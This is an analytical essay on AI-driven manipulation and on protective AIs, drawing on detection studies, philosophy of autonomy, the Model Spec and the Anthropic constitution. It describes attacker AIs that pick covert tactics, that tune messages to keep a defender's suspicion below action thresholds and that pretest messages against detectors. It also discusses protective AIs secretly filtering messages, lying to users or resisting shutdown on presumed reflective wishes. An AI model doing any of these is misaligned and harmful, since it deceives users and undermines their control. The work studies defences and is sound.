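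Subtler tactics are hard to tell apart, even for people who are looking for them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that secretly steered people towards harmful goals using any of 17 manipulative tactics. When two of the researchers labelled 100 of its replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. By comparison, agreement between the two researchers who checked the scripted tricks in *AI Watchdog* was 0.78.

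If two informed people often disagree about what counts as manipulation, a detector's accuracy score partly reflects whose labels the researchers used. *CogManip* (2026), which tests 13 models for manipulative behaviour across 1,000 scenarios, relies on an AI judge and acknowledges that judging covert manipulation is partly subjective. More capable detectors won't remove this disagreement, because it is about which labels are correct.

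Accuracy scores can also overstate a model's ability to recognise manipulation. On *MentalManip*, a 2024 dataset of film dialogues, Llama 2 13B labelled nearly every conversation manipulative and was right 72% of the time, because most of them were. GPT-4 Turbo was more selective and scored 63%. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024), GPT-4o scored between 72% and 78% on *MentalManip* dialogues that all three human reviewers had labelled the same way.

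*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) reports scores from 65% to 90% for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, with consistent weakness on messages that undermine a person's autonomy. That category is probably the closest to Wei Dai's scenario. These models and the one that *AI Watchdog* used are now old, so the best current models may do considerably better. But none of these tests involved months of conversation with an attacker trying to avoid detection.

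### Looking at the attacker instead of the message

After their classifier failed, Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose and record its tactic before writing each reply, and used this record to label the messages. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright, and several said the labels matched what they had already sensed. The chatbot could supply the labels because it had chosen the tactics itself, while a detector had to infer them from the replies.

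A defender with access to the attacker's AI could avoid much of this guesswork. Davidson suggests cross-examining a suspect AI by copying it, changing one detail of its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes. An investigator could copy the acquaintance's AI, remove the instruction to convert Christiano, and have the copy continue the same conversation many times. This would show roughly how far an AI without that instruction would have moved him, the honest average that the defender in the earlier calculation lacked.

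A company that runs AIs for its customers could do this, since it has both the model and the instructions. Christiano's own AI could not, because it has access only to the messages it receives. An attacker running a model on its own computers would have no reason to let anyone copy the model.

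## Certifying that a belief was formed without manipulation

Suppose Christiano has adopted the ideology after the months of conversation, and he asks his AI whether he came to it fairly. During the conversation, his AI needed only one clear sign of manipulation to warn him. To vouch for the belief now, it has to rule out every kind of manipulation, including kinds nobody has described.

How reassuring it is to find no sign of manipulation depends on the attacker. Suppose Christiano's AI initially assigns a 30% chance that the acquaintance manipulated him. It has a detector that catches 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If the detector finds nothing, the chance of manipulation falls to about 9%. But if the acquaintance's AI would have tested any manipulative messages on the same detector and sent only those that passed, the chance is about 32%. That is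 slightly above the initial 30% because the detector would have flagged some honest conversations but no manipulative ones.

Christiano's AI therefore needs positive evidence that he formed the belief fairly. It could try to show that what he heard was true, that the record of the conversation contains no sign of manipulation, that he would have reached the belief anyway, or that he endorses it on reflection. Each of these could serve as a certificate but fails in some cases.

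### What a certificate has to rule out

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so they would also disagree about what a certificate has to rule out. Jones and Bergen's definition requires manipulation to be covert, and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) takes the same view of online manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, a person plans an evening of drinking but agrees that it is a bad idea. Friends who know that the person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person reads them and decides not to drink. The paper counts this as manipulation because the friends hid what they were doing, even though the decision was a better one.

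The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) objects to the hidden-influence account of manipulation because people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure and still call them manipulation. Defenders of the account can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has made their own decision for a bad reason.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes three "levers" that a manipulator can adjust: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, people believe what is true and attend to what is relevant, want most to do what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move them away from these ideals, as when Iago makes Othello jealous of his faithful wife.

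For Noggle, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer thinks the ideals are. If a speaker describes starving children in vivid detail because they think the listener cares too little, the speaker is giving moral advice. Using the same words to distract the listener from an unrelated decision would be manipulation. On this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, although Noggle thinks this might be even worse than manipulation.

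This makes certification very difficult. To tell whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, one would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones already was and ought to be, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle concluded that society should encourage people to examine their own intentions instead of trying to punish manipulation, but that is little help with an AI, which may not have intentions.

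*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines deception and manipulation by their effects, regardless of intent. People are in "semi-ideal conditions" when they have all the available information relevant to a question and enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 40% likely and would settle on 60% in semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers their estimate to 30% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 90%, because both are further from 60% than 40% is.

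These accounts give different answers even in simple cases. The table applies them to three, counting both of Tarsney's categories as manipulation.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Intent to lead astray (Noggle) | Effect on beliefs and choices (Tarsney) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends secretly arrange for someone to read true, relevant articles | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, if the person would endorse the resulting choice |
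| Someone openly sulks to get their way when they know it isn't their turn | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, if the other person would not endorse giving in |
| A sincere believer openly persuades someone of a false theory | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if the listener would reject the theory in semi-ideal conditions |

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shlomo Cohen's view that influence ranges from clear manipulation to clearly innocent persuasion, with no sharp boundary between them. A certifier could still be useful if it stated which kinds of influence it had ruled out, such as lies or hidden aims, each of which requires different evidence.

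### Where a belief came from

Other philosophers have studied when a desire or value is a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's influential answer depends only on how someone's mind is arranged when they act. They act freely if they want to do something and also want that desire to move them. The philosopher Taylor Cyr describes a popular objection that someone could meet both of these conditions and still seem unfree, if they committed a terrible act because brainwashers had recently convinced them it was the best thing to do.

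John Christman tried to solve this problem by looking at a person's past. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers this approach a crucial advance on Frankfurt's theory. Under Christman's main condition, as Mele describes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited their ability to reflect.

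In an example of Mele's, covert psychological manipulation turns a woman named Beth into a psychological twin of her colleague Ann, who developed her values over many years. An examiner who interviewed both women would find the same values, held with the same conviction. On a historical account, Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, because of how each woman acquired them. No examination of Beth's present state of mind could therefore establish whether her values are her own.

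Mele also distinguishes positive historical requirements, under which something must have happened (for instance, the person thought the value over), from negative ones, under which something must not have happened (for instance, brainwashing). Ordinary people can meet a negative requirement more easily, since few could show how they came by most of their values. But a negative requirement is harder to certify, because the certifier must prove that something never happened.

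### The content is true

The simplest certificate would show that everything the person heard was true. This would rule out lies, but an attacker could still manipulate the person by choosing which truths to tell.

Suppose there are 20 true facts relevant to a claim, ten for it and ten against. Each fact for the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5, and each fact against it divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 50% and sees all 20 stays at 50%, because the facts cancel out. An attacker shows a reader who also starts at 50% only eight facts for the claim and two against. If the reader assumes these are a fair sample, the two facts against the claim cancel two of the eight for it, leaving six. The reader's odds rise from even to 1.5^6, or about 11.4 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

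Including two opposing facts makes the selection look fair. A random draw of ten of these 20 facts would include eight or more in favour only about 1.2% of the time, but the reader doesn't know that the full list is balanced.

A defender could bring the probability back to 50% by showing the reader the other ten facts, but real questions don't come with a complete list of facts. Noggle points out that nobody has a procedure for deciding which information is relevant to a situation. People can also disagree about which facts are independent. If the attacker's eight facts all came from three studies, it might be right to count them as three. Together with the two opposing facts, they would then support a probability of only 60%.

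Owain Evans and colleagues have suggested that people could protect themselves by asking a truthful AI whether they would change their mind about a topic after researching it for a day. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not sufficient. People usually can't ask an advertisement questions, and a capable AI could gain so much unwarranted trust that nobody thinks to ask.

### The record of the conversation is clean

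A certifier could check the facts and also read the whole conversation for flattery, pressure, changes of subject and other tricks. Noggle describes a case that would pass even this test. Two people are competing for the affection of a third. One is a noted chemist who annoys that third person by going on about his work at dinner. His rival mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that the chemist will go on about it.

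The rival's remark is relevant to the chemist's work, and the chemist may be grateful for it. Noggle still counts it as manipulation, because the rival made it to distract the chemist from what mattered that evening. If a well-meaning colleague had said the same thing, the transcript would be identical.

A certifier could learn more from a record of how the attacker produced its messages. Tarsney proposes labelling AI-generated content with the exact model that produced it, the prompt (the instructions the model received) and the unedited output. Christiano's AI could then see that the attacker's model had been instructed to convert him. But an attacker running its own model could ignore this rule and pose as a human friend, who would have no prompt to disclose.

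Even a complete record of one conversation leaves out other influences. The attacker might have introduced Christiano to several admirable people who already held the ideology, and then said little about the ideology directly. Evidence of a trick also doesn't prove that the trick worked. If the acquaintance lied about a minor point and Christiano changed his mind because of a different argument, the lie is a good reason to distrust the acquaintance but a weak reason to give up the belief.

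### The person would have reached the belief anyway

The acquaintance may have done harm even if Christiano would have adopted the ideology without ever meeting them, because people can reach the same belief for very different reasons. Suppose a town is planning a dam, and a resident is going to read an engineers' report on Friday that would turn her against it. On Monday, a campaigner frightens her with an invented story about a dam that collapsed, and she starts to oppose the plan. The campaigner has manipulated her, even though she would have opposed the plan by the end of the week anyway.

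The difference matters if the engineers later find a mistake and withdraw their report. Someone who relied on the report would reconsider, but the resident would have no reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar view from Massimo Renzo, who thinks that someone can be manipulated into doing what they have good reason to do, if they are led to do it for the wrong reason.

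This certificate also fails when there is more than one attacker. If two attackers promote the same ideology and either could convert Christiano, he would have adopted it without the first, but only because the second would have manipulated him.

The test can also be too strict. A friend may tell someone about a book they would never have found, and the book may change their life. They wouldn't have reached their new beliefs without the friend, yet nobody has manipulated them. A defender that insisted on this certificate would cast doubt on everything people can learn only from others.

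No one can observe what a particular person would have believed in different circumstances, but researchers can compare groups. Suppose 60% of people who talk to an AI end up believing a claim, compared with 40% of a control group. If the AI talked nobody out of the claim, two-thirds of the believers would have believed it anyway. Researchers can't tell which believers those are, so they can only say that each one has a 67% chance of having believed the claim without the AI.

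### The person endorses the belief on reflection

Christiano could instead consider how he came to hold his new belief and decide whether he still approves of it. This test, called reflective endorsement, would expose many ordinary cases of manipulation. Someone who learned that a friendly acquaintance had been following instructions to convert them might well feel used and reconsider.

Asking people whether they still approve of a belief after reviewing how they formed it fails as a test if the manipulator has changed the standards they use when they reflect. Suppose an attacker persuades someone that feeling uneasy about an idea is a sign of cowardice, and then introduces an ideology. When that person later examines their beliefs, they take any unease as a reason to believe more firmly, so they could read the whole transcript and still approve. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, participants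 trusted the misleading AI more than the honest one, so people's own impressions can be a poor guide to how fairly an AI has treated them.

Christman later proposed that a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on an accurate account of how they acquired it. This test is stricter than asking whether someone likes their values, but Beth might still pass. She might learn everything about the manipulation and be glad it happened, because she would judge it by the values it gave her.

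People can also fail the test even if no one has manipulated them. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that requiring reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflecting can disturb people's commitments. Someone might start to doubt an ordinary loyalty to their home town just because they tried to justify it.

Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions are a more demanding version of the same idea, because the person also receives all the relevant information. In the example with 20 facts, that would bring the reader back to 50%. But Tarsney deliberately doesn't require people to reason well, since someone would then have to decide what good reasoning is. So a person could have all the information and still judge it by standards an attacker gave them.

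The result may therefore depend on whether one tests the person as they were before the conversation or as they are now. After a month in a library, the earlier Christiano might have rejected the ideology, while the present one might become more convinced of it. Tarsney's definition doesn't specify which of them to test. The earlier Christiano seems the better judge of whether the acquaintance manipulated him, but no one can test him now.

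Researchers could put other people in conditions close to semi-ideal and see what they conclude. Tarsney estimates that evaluating one AI model this way would take at least thousands of hours of work, and he considers it unrealistic on a large scale. He proposes using a smaller number of careful human investigations to train defensive AIs, which would add missing context to other AIs' statements.

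A certifier could also combine these tests, requiring true content, a clean record and endorsement with full information. That would rule out most crude manipulation. But Christiano could pass all three whether an honest friend had changed his mind or the acquaintance had gradually changed his standards. A further requirement that he would have reached the belief anyway might exclude the acquaintance's influence, but it would exclude the honest friend's too.

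### Who certifies the certifier

Whoever issues a certificate also has beliefs about what makes an argument fair, and somebody may have manipulated those beliefs. A second certifier could check the first, but a third would then have to check the second, and so on. The same regress can arise within one person, because manipulation may also have shaped the standards they use to examine a belief.

Using several certifiers helps if they are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any given certifier. The chance of corrupting a majority is about 2.8% with three independent certifiers and 0.9% with five. But if all five learned their standards from the same AI, an attacker who corrupted that AI would control them all, and the chance of a corrupted majority could still be 10%.

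Christiano could also use a certifier from before the attack. If he had stored a copy of his AI in January, the acquaintance could not have influenced it after that. The copy could point out where his new views differed from his old ones. But it would have no information about what he had learned since, so it might object to good changes as well as bad ones. He would still have to decide which objections to accept, using judgement that the acquaintance may have altered.

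Tarsney's defensive AIs face the same difficulty. He would want strong assurances that their training was politically neutral before any government required people to use them, and he suggests collecting the human training feedback from a random sample of the population. This would keep a company or party from choosing reviewers who agree with it, but it would help much less against a manipulator who had already influenced much of the population.

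A certificate can be useful despite the regress, since people rely on auditors and judges without proving that nobody has ever influenced them. But the regress has to stop at something people already trust, which could be a procedure instead of a person or an AI.

### Comparing AI's influence with a fair procedure

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests one such procedure, the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

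The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The topics included taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of AI chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers set the models up as discussion partners and did not tell them to persuade anyone.

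People discussed the proposals for an average of about ten minutes, and their ratings changed by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Proposals that gained support in these conversations tended to have gained support in the deliberative polls too. This pattern held for the questions about American politics and those about chatbots, and was unlikely to be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern in the control group, but that group was a third as large, so the result was less precise.

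The deliberative polls had reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations had no detectable effect on it. Overall, opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to the AI, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than human opponents would have, but they did not test this.

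The results are mildly reassuring about ordinary AI assistants. They don't show that any particular participant formed a belief fairly, because the comparison uses average changes across many people. It also measures only the direction of those changes, not how the AI caused them. If a deliberative poll had increased support for an energy policy, an AI that raised support by frightening people would score as well as one that informed them. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that AI may change minds very differently from deliberation, and advise against using the comparison as a training target.

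They also didn't test a model that was trying to manipulate people, so nobody knows whether one would do worse. An attacker who cared about only one of the 65 proposals could influence opinion on that one and behave well on the rest, and the overall relationship would barely change. The researchers recommend investigating large differences on single questions, especially ones that benefit the company that made the model.

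Deliberative polls don't fully escape the regress either, because experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All their participants were American, and people elsewhere may not accept this kind of deliberation as the right standard.

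The method is best suited to checking a widely used assistant, whose makers or regulators could repeat the comparison with each new version. It would be much less useful to Christiano, because he is one person and no poll has measured how a fair discussion of his acquaintance's ideology would affect people's values.

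## How respect for autonomy limits a protective AI

An AI that is fairly sure someone is manipulating its principal still has to decide what it may do about it. Suppose Lena, a student who has just moved to a new city, befriends Oskar on an online forum. Over several months, he interests her in a movement whose members live together and pool their savings. Oskar has an AI write his messages. Lena's AI, which is just as capable, reads them as they arrive and suspects that he is following a plan. Lena enjoys his company and hasn't asked for help.

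### From information to isolation

The mildest thing her AI can do is supply information, such as accounts by former members or the movement's rules on getting money back. This works against lies and one-sided selections of facts, and it takes Lena only the time to read. Oskar can supply information too, and he can leave out whatever doesn't suit him, whereas her AI has to include the movement's good points if she is to judge for herself.

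A warning goes further, because the AI is telling Lena what to think about a person. It could alert her to a pattern across months of messages that no single fact would reveal. But if Oskar is honest, the warning may spoil a friendship, and she can't easily forget it. Oskar might also warn her early on that her AI will call him dangerous because its makers dislike independent thinkers. Then, when her AI does warn her, it will seem to prove him right.

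Her AI could also delay a decision, for instance by holding a bank transfer for a week. This protects her from hasty choices and gives the effect of a single conversation time to fade. But she loses a week, and sometimes the opportunity itself, such as a room in the movement's house. Oskar doesn't have to wait for anything, and he can invent a deadline. If he is patient, though, a week's delay hardly bothers him.

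Her AI might filter Oskar's messages, passing on his arguments in flat language and removing the compliments. That would weaken flattery and emotional pressure, but it would also remove much of what makes him a friend, along with the evidence she needs to check whether her AI is right about him. Only the defender can filter the messages she receives, but Oskar can still persuade her to mute the friends who disagree with him.

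If her AI argues back, she still sees every message, but two AIs are now trying to persuade her. Arguing back can expose a bad argument that she would have missed. It also takes up her attention, and her opinion of the movement may come to depend on which AI argues better. The conspiracy-theory experiments suggest that honesty makes a persuader only slightly less effective, but her AI must also avoid guilt, flattery and appeals timed for when she is tired.

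Cutting off contact stops everything Oskar might try, including techniques nobody has described, but Lena loses a friend and possibly most of her social contact in a new city. If her AI suspects that other people could be recruiters too, it has to cut them off as well. Oskar may also want to isolate her by encouraging her to drop sceptical relatives, and for that he needs only the agreement he is already working to get.

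The attacker does need Lena to want to keep talking to him, which rules out a good deal of crude pressure. But she can react only to what she notices, so a skilful attacker can keep her talking while misleading her.

### How sure the defender has to be

Suppose a measure leaves Lena worse off by *c* if Oskar is honest and better off by *b* if he is manipulating her. If her AI puts the probability of manipulation at *p*, the measure is worth taking when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). The values of *b* and *c* in the table are invented.

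| Measure | Cost if Oskar is honest | Benefit if he is manipulating her | Probability of manipulation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| One-week delay | 4 | 40 | 9.1% |
| Filtering | 15 | 50 | 23% |
| Cutting off contact | 60 | 80 | 43% |

Oskar can exploit these thresholds. If his AI can predict what hers will conclude, it can keep her estimate below 23% and get every message through unfiltered. Oskar has no threshold to meet and can send any message he expects to help him.

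Inaccurate detectors make the problem worse. If one message in a hundred were manipulative, fewer than 4% of warnings would be correct at the error rates in the *AI Watchdog* experiment. By the figures in the table, a detector this inaccurate wouldn't justify even a warning.

Someone also has to choose the numbers, including how much Oskar's friendship is worth. That depends on Lena's values, and an AI that answers for her has started to decide how she should live. If the AI asks her instead, Oskar can influence her answer.

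### Deferring to someone who may be under influence

The harm isolation would do is a good reason to think that respect for autonomy puts defenders at a real disadvantage. Isolation is the most reliable defence, but it would deprive Lena of the conversations that Christiano thinks deliberation depends on, and of the moral development that Wei Dai wants to protect. Even if she is wrong about the movement, she might learn from Oskar that she would like to own less and live with other people, and isolation would prevent that too.

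Lena's AI faces a different problem if she tells it to stop reading Oskar's messages. AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. They value this because people may need to fix an AI that has the wrong goals. But a corrigible AI would also obey Lena's order, even if Oskar had talked her into giving it. Wei Dai concluded that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety.

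In the same discussion, another participant replied that an AI could defer to an idealised version of Lena, or to what she would say in some safe environment, instead of to Lena as she is now. Wei Dai answered that even idealised humans may not be perfectly safe.

Christiano wants AIs to serve what people would prefer on reflection, including their preference for staying in control. People often can't tell whether they are in control of a situation, so an AI can't satisfy that preference just by asking them. Wei Dai warned that an AI might decide, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist when the user tried to shut it down. Christiano expects an AI to be right on average when it departs from what people tell it, provided it understands them well and knows how uncertain it is.

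Oskar's AI can attack by looking for situations in which Lena's AI misjudges what she would want, and steering her into them. Lena's AI would then protect her less well than its average accuracy in ordinary situations suggests.

OpenAI favors deference in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026 and listed human agency among its five core values. In new passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI wants a model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to more time for thought, and to raise these points where appropriate. For example, it might suggest that the user would regret sending an angry email. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone will eventually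 decide as a decision they have already made, because OpenAI thinks this risks "paternalism or worse".

Lena's AI could therefore explain why it expects her to regret joining the movement, but it would have to stop reading the messages if she insisted. OpenAI accepts results like this. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own.

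This policy stops Oskar from commanding Lena's AI directly. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text that a user quotes from someone else has no authority over the model, so any instructions hidden in Oskar's messages should have no effect. thezvi found the order of authority essentially unchanged in the new edition. But Lena's own instructions have authority, so Oskar can get the same result by persuading her to give the instructions herself.

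She could also change what her AI tells her about the movement. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI doesn't want models to slant their answers towards what a user seems to want to hear, but users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective. As Lena warms to the movement, her AI should keep describing it neutrally until she asks it to describe it as a believer would.

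### When interference is justified

One reply is that respecting Lena's judgement doesn't handicap a defender, because her judgement is what it is there to defend. If her AI invented a scandal about Oskar and she dropped him because of it, the AI would have bypassed her judgement just as he had tried to. Her beliefs would then depend on which AI was the better manipulator.

The reply is convincing about lies and secret filtering, but much less so about open interference. An AI that announces it is holding a transfer for a week hasn't bypassed Lena's judgement, because she knows what it is doing and can object. It has acted paternalistically, by interfering with her choices for her own good, and that may be right or wrong for other reasons.

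The scope of the reply also depends on the definition of manipulation. Under Tarsney's definition, the invented scandal would deceive Lena but wouldn't manipulate her, provided she would have made the same choice with full information. And she might prefer one lie from her own AI to losing her savings.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential account of when paternalism is acceptable in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides choices that people make voluntarily and with full information. He accepted soft paternalism, which interferes with a harmful choice only when the choice is substantially involuntary, or when a brief interference is needed to find out whether it is. In the usual example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Someone may pull him back because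 he doesn't want to fall into the river.

Soft paternalism seems to justify intervention by Lena's AI if it can establish that Oskar manipulated her into a choice, because such a choice isn't fully voluntary. But the AI may be unable to establish this even with access to every message. Feinberg's allowance for brief interference is more useful here, because it supports holding the transfer while the AI asks Lena some questions. It doesn't support cutting Oskar off indefinitely if her answers are inconclusive.

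Feinberg also thought that a choice needs to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. Lena's AI would then need little reason to question a transfer of all her savings, but a very good reason to stop her going to a meeting. This standard fits financial decisions better than convictions. Everybody agrees that losing one's savings is a harm, but Lena and her sceptical relatives disagree about whether joining the movement would harm her.

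Age offers a simpler test of who needs protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. But an age limit doesn't help with an adult like Lena, whose judgement may be impaired by one friendship.

### Consent given in advance

Lena could settle some of these questions before she meets anyone like Oskar. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, someone similarly authorises others to overrule their later wishes. Some people with bipolar disorder sign one so that doctors can treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time. British gamblers can use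 GAMSTOP to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel early.

Suppose that in January, Lena tells her AI to hold any large payment to someone she has known for less than a year, and to notify her sister. This removes much of the objection to paternalism, because her AI would be carrying out her own plan. Her AI also wouldn't have to recognise manipulation or work out Oskar's intentions, because the rule depends only on the size of the payment and how long she has known the recipient.

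In June, Oskar tells Lena that the rule is an insult to their friendship, and she orders her AI to cancel it. If the AI obeys at once, the rule protects her only from attackers who can't persuade her to cancel it. If the AI refuses, she loses the right to change her mind, even though she may have got to know Oskar and decided that he is trustworthy.

OpenAI's new Model Spec, as thezvi describes it, would have the AI let users override rules they set for themselves. Suppose a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a lava cake without mentioning the rule, the model checks with them first. If they say they want the cake despite the rule, it places the order. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least by making a rule considerably harder to undo.

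A company could probably offer that without breaking OpenAI's rules. The 2025 edition ranks developers' instructions above users', so a developer could build an app in which cancelling a rule takes two weeks. Lena would choose the app in January, and the model would have to enforce the wait in June.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, because he sees his ideals as part of who he is. In middle age he loses those ideals and asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thought she might reasonably believe that she had made her promise to the young man, and that the older man couldn't release her from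 it.

This supports Lena's January self if we think her January values were more truly hers. But all we know about the nobleman is that he changed, and people's ideals often change for the better. The psychiatric contract has a firmer basis, because a doctor can recognise mania by signs such as going days without sleep, whatever the patient now believes. Nobody has a comparable test for ideological influence. If the only sign that Lena has lost her judgement is that she disagrees with what she said in January, the contract treats every change of mind as an illness.

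Attackers can also use Ulysses contracts. Once Lena has joined, the movement might encourage her to tell her AI that any future doubts will be moments of weakness, and that it should ignore them and call her group leader. An AI that always sided with the earlier instruction would then help keep her in the movement. Advance consent can protect whatever values a person has when they give it, including values that someone has just manipulated them into holding.

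A waiting period is a reasonable compromise. Suppose 100 people ask to cancel a rule like Lena's, 20 because they are being manipulated and 80 because they have sincerely changed their minds. If a two-week wait leads a quarter of the manipulated group to reconsider, it protects five people. The other 80 wait a total of 160 weeks, or 32 weeks for each person protected. That could well be worth it to protect life savings, but hardly to stop someone from ordering a lava cake. Refusing every request might protect all 20, but it would permanently hold the other 80 to a rule they no longer want.

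The wait helps less if Oskar keeps talking to Lena every day, since he can use the two weeks to strengthen her resolve. She could also require her sister's agreement. If Oskar had a 30% chance of persuading each of them, independently, his chance of persuading both would be 9%. But this gives her sister power over her, which would be dangerous if Oskar were a friend helping Lena get away from a controlling family. Advance consent is therefore safest when it covers a few specific acts that are hard to reverse and expires on a fixed date.

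### Legal and company rules

The law also somewhat restrains Oskar's side. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three conditions hold. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The article separately bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

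Lena would have trouble using this against Oskar. She would need to show that she wouldn't have handed over her savings without his AI's techniques, which is very hard to prove about one person. If his messages contained only true statements and respectable arguments, a court might not call them manipulative at all. Adopting the movement's values probably wouldn't count as significant harm by itself. The Act's duties for users of AI systems also don't apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which might exempt Oskar if he were recruiting on his own account.

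The prohibition restricts a protective AI much less. If Lena's AI secretly filtered her messages, it might well be using a deceptive technique, but it would break Article 5 only if it also caused or risked significant harm. So European law leaves protective AIs considerable freedom, and most of the restraint on them comes from the companies that make them.

Those companies mostly restrict manipulation whatever its purpose. In the 2025 edition of its Spec, OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and thezvi reports that the 2026 edition keeps this commitment. It should stop Oskar from using an OpenAI model to manipulate Lena into converting, and it should also stop her AI from using manipulation to bring her back. Neither is guaranteed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*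 reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants its Claude models to have. Claude may use evidence and sound arguments to influence people, but it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass anyone's rational agency. Businesses that build products on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy.

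The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, so they don't forbid it from writing a persuasive essay for a user. If Oskar asked for help with a message praising the movement, Claude's decision should depend mainly on how much harm it expected, and a single friendly message looks harmless. Lena's AI, which speaks to her on its own behalf, would have to follow the honesty rules in every message.

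Anthropic also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Lena's AI could apply this test to anything it did about Oskar. It could tell her that it was holding a transfer or summarising his messages, and she could then overrule it. But it couldn't tell her that it was deleting his compliments, because that would only work if she didn't know.

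## When the protected person's own values are changed

Suppose Lena's AI tells her everything it suspects about Oskar and delays her transfer, but she thinks it over and joins the movement anyway. By the summer she believes in it. Her AI still tries to do what she wants, so it now works for the movement.

### How value capture happens

The developers of Lena's AI built it to do what she wants, not specifically to protect her savings or her friendships. It guarded her savings because she wanted to keep them. Oskar can therefore leave the AI alone and try to change what Lena wants. Once she wants the movement to have her money, her AI finds the quickest way to send it. It may also help her write to her old friends about joining, in the style each will find most convincing.

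In value capture, an attacker changes the protected person's values so that an AI aligned with that person serves the attacker's ends. Christiano called this danger "persuasion as fragility".

Value capture is also hard to reverse. If Lena's sister tries to persuade her to return to her old values, Lena may see this as an attack on her new life and ask her AI for protection. The AI can point out facts her sister has left out, or suggest answering the messages another day. The better the AI is at defence, the harder it is to change Lena's mind back.

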